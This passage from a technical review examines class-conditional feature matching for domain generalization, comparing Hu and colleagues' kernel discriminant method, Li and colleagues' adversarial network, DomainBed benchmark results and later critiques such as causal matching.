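| Between-class scatter | Squared distance between a class mean and the overall mean, weighted by the size of the class | Large |

The average domain discrepancy enforces class-conditional matching. But a projection can bring the domains together by pulling all the data together, including examples from different classes. Hu and colleagues consider this a major weakness of earlier kernel methods and introduced the average class discrepancy to prevent it. Between-class scatter also separates the classes, but large classes dominate it, whereas the average class discrepancy gives every pair of classes the same weight. The method also uses within-class scatter because two classes with well-separated means can still overlap if their examples are widely spread.

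The projection gives each image q new features, each a weighted sum of the image's kernel similarities to the n source images. An n × q matrix B holds the weights. Hu and colleagues choose B to maximise the ratio

[ρ · class discrepancy + (1 − ρ) · between-class scatter] / [γ · domain discrepancy + α · within-class scatter + tr(BᵀKB)]

Here K contains the similarities between all pairs of source images. The term tr(BᵀKB) measures the size of the projection and keeps it from growing too large. The constants ρ, γ and α weight the terms.

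For a single new feature with weights b, both halves of the ratio are quadratic, so the ratio has the form bᵀAb / bᵀMb for two known matrices A and M. Multiplying b by a constant doesn't change it. One can therefore fix bᵀMb = 1 and maximise bᵀAb, which leads to the generalized eigenvalue problem

Ab = λMb

Multiplying both sides by bᵀ shows that λ is the value of the ratio. The eigenvector with the largest λ therefore gives the best feature, and those with the next largest values give the others. To find several features together, the derivation in the appendix uses the constraint BᵀMB = I, which stops all the columns of B from being copies of the best one. Standard software solves this problem directly, without the alternating search of Gong and colleagues or an adversarial game. But the method needs an n × n table of similarities, which has 100 million entries for 10,000 images.

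To classify a target image, the method projects it, finds the nearest source image in the new space and copies its label. The published algorithm also centres the target data by subtracting the average over the target images, so the prediction for one image depends on the others. This step uses no labels and leaves B unchanged, but it can remove a shift that affects the whole target domain. That is a mild form of adaptation, so it does not fit neatly with domain generalization.

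The training objective drops the assumption of stable class proportions because it never requires P(T(X)) to match across domains. The average domain discrepancy compares each class only with the same class in other domains, and it weights all classes equally. Class sizes still affect both kinds of scatter, and the final predictions are not corrected for the target domain's class proportions. The missing correction hardly matters if the projection separates the classes well, because the nearest source image then has the right label whatever the proportions. But if the classes overlap, the best prediction in that region depends on how common each class is in the target domain, which is information unavailable to the nearest-neighbour rule.

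### What the risk bounds depend on

Hu and colleagues also derive two bounds on the loss after projection. They build on the framework of *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (2017), where a classifier takes two inputs, an example and the feature distribution of its domain. That paper proves that the error of its method approaches the best possible as the number of domains and the number of examples in each domain grow, including the unlabelled examples from the test domain. Hu and colleagues likewise assume that domains are drawn at random from a fixed population, and that examples are then drawn from each domain.

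Their generalization bound limits the gap between the average loss on the source data and the expected loss on a new domain from the same population. With C source domains of n̄ examples each, and leaving out constants and smaller terms, the gap is at most about

1/√C + √tr(BᵀKB) · ( √(log C / n̄) + 1/√C )

A large projection weakens the bound, which is a reason to have tr(BᵀKB) in the denominator of the training ratio. More examples per domain shrink only the term with n̄. The terms with 1/√C shrink only with more domains, and slowly. With three domains, which is typical in image experiments, 1/√C is 0.58, and it reaches 0.1 only with a hundred.

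The other bound concerns excess risk, the amount by which the learned classifier's loss on the target domain exceeds that of the best classifier of the same kind. It depends on tr(BᵀKB) and the total number of examples n, and shrinks like 1/√n regardless of the number of domains. This is too optimistic, because the proof applies a standard theorem for examples drawn independently from the target distribution, and the source examples come from other distributions. For example, a million photographs from two cameras would make the bound tiny, however unusual the third camera. The generalization bound is therefore more reliable.

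Both bounds cover smooth kernel classifiers of limited size, not the nearest-neighbour rule that the method uses. Neither bound includes the average domain discrepancy, so both also hold for any projection with the same tr(BᵀKB), whether or not it matches the classes across domains. They therefore give no evidence that features invariant in the source domains will stay invariant in a new one. Yeom and colleagues have a further bound that addresses the new domain, but it includes the distance between the target domain and a mixture of the source domains, which one can't measure without target data. *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2020) constructs a case in which a classifier satisfies class-conditional invariance and still fails in the target domain.

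## Does matching within classes improve accuracy on unseen domains?

Li and colleagues tested their deep network on three image collections with four domains each. They trained on three domains and tested on the fourth, using each domain as the target once. Rotated MNIST contains handwritten digits rotated by 0°, 30°, 60° or 90°. VLCS combines photographs of birds, cars, chairs, dogs and people from four older datasets. PACS shows seven kinds of object in photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches.

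The table gives average target accuracy in per cent, calculated from the paper's results for the individual domains.

| Training | Rotated MNIST | VLCS | PACS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pooled training | 85.7 | 67.3 | 65.3 |
| Marginal matching | 87.4 | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Class discriminators only | 86.7 | 68.9 | 69.3 |
| Class-balanced discriminator only | 88.1 | 68.7 | 66.4 |
| Full method | 88.2 | 69.6 | 68.9 |

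The full method beat pooled training by 2.3 to 3.6 points, but marginal matching achieved about two thirds of that gain on Rotated MNIST and PACS. The advantage of matching within classes is only 0.9 to 1.4 points, and the paper gives no error bars, so this advantage could be partly due to chance. The paper also does not explain how the researchers chose the matching weight λ.

Which kind of discriminator helped more depended on the dataset. On the digits, the class-balanced discriminator accounted for nearly all the improvement, and using the class discriminators alone gave lower accuracy than marginal matching. Each class had only 80 to 160 training images per domain, which is consistent with the concern that a discriminator for a single class memorises its images. On PACS, however, accuracy was higher with the class discriminators alone than with both kinds. Li and colleagues attribute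 this to the large differences between the PACS domains, including differences in class proportions, but the class-balanced discriminator was meant to handle differences in class proportions. When photos were the target, the full method was also less accurate (78.7%) than marginal matching (80.4%).

Matching helped most with digits at 0° and 90°, which lie outside the range of the source angles. The full method gained 3.0 and 4.4 points over pooled training at those angles, compared with 1.4 and 1.2 points at 30° and 60°. At 90°, though, marginal matching came within about one point of the full method.

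### The kernel method against a support vector machine

Hu and colleagues first used artificial data to test how well multidomain discriminant analysis handles changing class proportions. The data had two features, three classes, two source domains and one target domain. In eight of the nine settings, one source domain had unequal class proportions. The method's accuracy ranged from 91% to 97%. The kernel method that Li, Gong and colleagues published in 2018 scored 75% to 92%. Domain-invariant component analysis, an older form of marginal matching, scored 54% to 95% and tied with the new method once.

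The researchers tuned the methods on one labelled sample from the target domain and tested them on another, so this was not quite domain generalization. The target domain was also far from the source data, with class means for the first feature between 8 and 10, compared with 1 to 5.5 in the source domains. A nearest-neighbour classifier on the raw features scored 33%, the same as guessing. The new method subtracts the target average before classifying, which probably explains part of its lead over that baseline.

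For photographs, Hu and colleagues used features from a pretrained network and tuned the methods on the source domains only. On Office-Caltech, their method was the most accurate in all six cases reported, by 0.4 to 2.0 points. They left out four other cases because the nearest-neighbour classifier's accuracy on them already exceeded 90%.

On VLCS, a plain support vector machine trained on the pooled source data beat every domain generalization method in six of ten cases. It averaged 67.4% over the ten, compared with 66.8% for the new method. Hu and colleagues suspect that the classes in VLCS overlap, which would make it risky to copy the label of the nearest source image. They suggest combining the projection with a support vector machine.

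A better comparison for the projection itself is kernel Fisher discriminant analysis, which also separates the classes and classifies by nearest neighbour, but ignores the domains. The new method beat it by an average of 4.3 points on VLCS and 2.6 on Office-Caltech. So the projection seems to help a nearest-neighbour classifier, although the method differs from Fisher analysis in more than the matching term.

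Hu and colleagues did not compare their method with the 2018 deep network, but their support vector machine casts some doubt on that network's results. It averaged 71.8% on the four VLCS tests with a single target domain, above the 69.6% that Li and colleagues reported for their full method. Li and colleagues' own support vector machine reached only 54.2%. The two groups used different kernels and pretrained features, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the gap of more than 17 points between the two support vector machines suggests that the 2018 baseline was weak.

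### A larger test with equal conditions

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, by Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, argued that published comparisons were unreliable because researchers used different networks and different amounts of tuning, and some did not explain how they chose their settings. Choosing settings is especially hard in domain generalization because there is no target data to check them on. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore regard a method as incomplete if it has no rule for choosing its settings.

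The first version of their benchmark, DomainBed, from July 2020, covered nine training methods and seven image collections. For each method and target domain, they tried 20 random combinations of settings and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. On photographs and drawings they used ResNet-50, a deeper and newer network than AlexNet, pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection. They also varied the training images with random crops, flips and colour changes.

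The table shows average target accuracy in per cent over all seven collections, for three ways of choosing the settings.

| Data used to choose the settings | Plain pooled training | Marginal adversarial matching | Class-conditional adversarial matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused images from the source domains | 67.0 | 66.4 | 66.1 |
| Each source domain held out in turn | 63.8 | 61.2 | 61.1 |
| Unused images from the target domain | 68.9 | 68.2 | 68.7 |

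Pooled training came out ahead every time, and none of the other eight methods exceeded its average by more than one point. On PACS, it reached 85.7% when the settings were chosen on source data, 20 points more than Li and colleagues had reported for pooled training. Matching had added at most 4 points to their network, so a better network, more varied images and careful tuning evidently mattered far more. On Rotated MNIST, pooled training and class-conditional matching both scored 98.0%. DomainBed used many more digits, and angles only 15° apart, which left little for matching to improve.

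Class-conditional matching did well on VLCS, which the averages obscure. When settings were chosen on target images, it was the best of the nine methods there, at 80.2% against 77.8% for pooled training. This gain of 2.4 points is close to the 2.3 points in the original paper, but it shrank to 0.8 points when settings were chosen on source images. Good settings for VLCS seem to exist, but accuracy on the source domains is a poor way to find them. On PACS, class-conditional matching was less accurate than pooled training under all three rules for choosing settings.

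DomainBed's public code differs from the 2018 design in using a single discriminator for all classes instead of separate ones. This discriminator receives the label as a learned vector added to the representation. The benchmark therefore tests class-conditional adversarial matching in general, and the original architecture might do somewhat better or worse.

### Where the method stands in recent comparisons

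Class-conditional adversarial matching is still a common baseline and still trails pooled training. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) reports average accuracies over five collections of 63.3% for pooled training, 62.6% for marginal matching and 62.0% for class-conditional matching. Yeom and colleagues report 68.9%, 68.7% and 67.9% for the same methods over four of those collections. The two papers don't independently confirm each other, because their class-conditional results agree to the decimal on all four shared collections and probably come from the same earlier runs.

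Vuong and colleagues also combined matching with SWAD, a technique that averages a network's weights over many training steps. Neither kind of matching improved on this stronger baseline. SWAD alone reached 66.9%, and adding either marginal or class-conditional matching gave 66.8%.

To explain the failures, Vuong and colleagues use an inequality for two domains. Leaving aside the exact choice of distance,

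distance between class proportions ≤ distance between representations + error in domain 1 + error in domain 2

In the earlier example, where 50% of cases are positive in one domain and 90% in the other, the two errors must add up to at least 0.4, the difference in class proportions, if the representations are identical. This is a sound objection to marginal matching. Vuong and colleagues extend it to class-conditional matching, but it doesn't apply there in the same way. Even when matching within classes is perfect, the overall representations differ if the class proportions do, so the inequality allows both errors to be zero.

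Vuong and colleagues' other argument applies to both kinds of matching. A classifier can generalize only if the representation keeps all the information about the label that is stable across domains, and no later layer can restore what the representation has lost. A matching penalty may remove some of this information along with the differences between domains. They think weight averaging helps because it combines several versions of the representation, each of which may have kept different information.

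The proposed method compares only examples for which the classifier makes the same prediction. It raised average accuracy from 63.3% to 64.6% without SWAD and from 66.9% to 67.9% with it. It still aligns parts of the data separately, so the results are evidence against the usual way of matching within classes more than against the general idea of aligning parts separately.

Yeom and colleagues provide more direct support for the idea. Their training loss pulls each image's features towards the average for its class in the other source domains, and away from the averages for other classes. Hu and colleagues had combined the same two aims in a kernel method. Adding this loss to pooled training raised accuracy on VLCS from 77.5% to 79.6% overall, and from 64.3% to 66.9% on the worst domain. The complete method, which also simulates unseen domains by holding out source domains and mixes training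 examples, averaged 73.0% over four collections, compared with 72.0% for SWAD. It took 45% longer to train than pooled training.

Yeom and colleagues include five collections altered so that class proportions differ strongly between domains, where one would expect class-conditional matching to do best. They take the baseline results from an earlier study. Class-conditional adversarial matching was less accurate than pooled training on four of the five, with a gap of 5.0 points on wildlife photos from camera traps. However, pooled training scored 97.1% on the altered PACS, compared with 85.5% on the standard version, so the test domains were probably present in training, and the results may be weak evidence about unseen domains.

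### Puppies in one domain, adult dogs in another

Mahajan, Tople and Sharma, in *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching*, object to the goal of matching feature distributions within each class. A class contains different kinds of objects, and the mix can vary between domains. When it does, even features that correctly describe the objects have within-class distributions that differ between domains.

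Suppose 90% of puppies and 50% of adult dogs have a round face. If 80% of the dogs in one photo collection are puppies, 82% of its dogs have round faces. In a second collection with only 20% puppies, the share is 58%. A discriminator for dogs can use face shape to guess the collection, so training will weaken this feature in the representation, even though puppies look the same in both collections and so do adult dogs. Class-balanced weights don't help, because they correct the number of dogs but not the proportion of puppies among them.

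Mahajan, Tople and Sharma's remedy is to give two images the same representation if they show the same object, instead of merely the same class. Rotating a digit by several angles produces such pairs. For other data, their algorithm MatchDG starts from random pairs within each class and improves them by learning which images are most alike. Their matching methods were competitive in accuracy with earlier methods on rotated digits, clothing images, PACS and chest X-rays. The approach is harder to justify when two domains share no objects, since even the best available pair may then differ in ways that matter.

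Another option is to create the missing counterparts. In *Cross Domain Generative Augmentation*, Hemati, Beitollahi and colleagues (2023) argue that no fixed penalty can remove every kind of difference between domains. They use the image generator Stable Diffusion to turn a photo of a dog into a painting or cartoon of a dog, and train on the original and generated images without a matching term. With settings chosen on source data, average accuracy over PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet rose from 64.3% to 66.6%. However, Stable Diffusion was trained on a vast number of web images, which probably included the target styles.

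### When a hidden factor affects both features and label

In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) ask which invariance to expect when domains differ in a hidden factor. If the factor affects only the label, and the label causes the features, then P(X|Y) stays the same across domains. Class-conditional invariance is then a reasonable goal, but the raw features already have it, so matching has nothing to correct. If the factor affects only the features, and the features cause the label, then P(Y|X) stays the same. If the factor affects both, neither conditional distribution has to stay the same. Age could do this at the flu clinics by influencing both who catches flu and who coughs.

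Matching within classes is most useful between these extremes, when the hidden factor disturbs only some effects of the label. Reddy and colleagues found that P(X|Y) differed between domains in all eight tabular datasets they measured, on topics such as income, hospital readmission and diabetes. They also judge that the features cause the label in 11 of 16 datasets from recent benchmarks, in which case the argument for class-conditional matching does not apply.

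They conclude that, when a hidden factor affects both sides, a method should learn relationships specific to each domain. Their argument relies on the formula

I(Y; Ŷ) = I(T(X); Y | E) − I(T(X); Y | Ŷ)

where Ŷ is the prediction, E the domain and I the mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. The formula can't hold in general. Take two clinics of equal size where 10% and 90% of patients have flu, and suppose a test identifies flu perfectly. Its result carries one bit of information about flu, but the formula gives only 0.47 bits, even if age affects both flu and some other measured symptom.

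The experiments still give reason not to assume that invariance helps. XGBoost, a standard decision-tree method, averaged 77.0% on new domains, compared with 64.9% for invariant risk minimization. Reddy and colleagues did not test any class-conditional matching method.

### Zhang's work after 2019

Zhang's later work concentrates on modelling what changes between domains. In 2020, Zhang, Gong and colleagues used several source domains to learn which parts of the joint distribution vary, then inferred the target labels from the resulting graph (*Domain Adaptation as a Problem of Inference on Graphical Models*). In 2021, Stojanov, Li and colleagues, including Zhang, argued that one fixed transformation for all domains can discard useful information, and made the transformation depend on the domain (*Domain Adaptation with Invariant Representation Learning*). In 2022, Kong, Xie and colleagues,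 including Zhang, separated the hidden variables behind the data whose distribution changes from those whose distribution stays fixed (*Partial Disentanglement for Domain Adaptation*). The 2025 method of Ng, Li and colleagues also sorts hidden variables by their causal relation to the label. All four methods use unlabelled target data, so they address domain adaptation rather than the harder problem of unseen domains.
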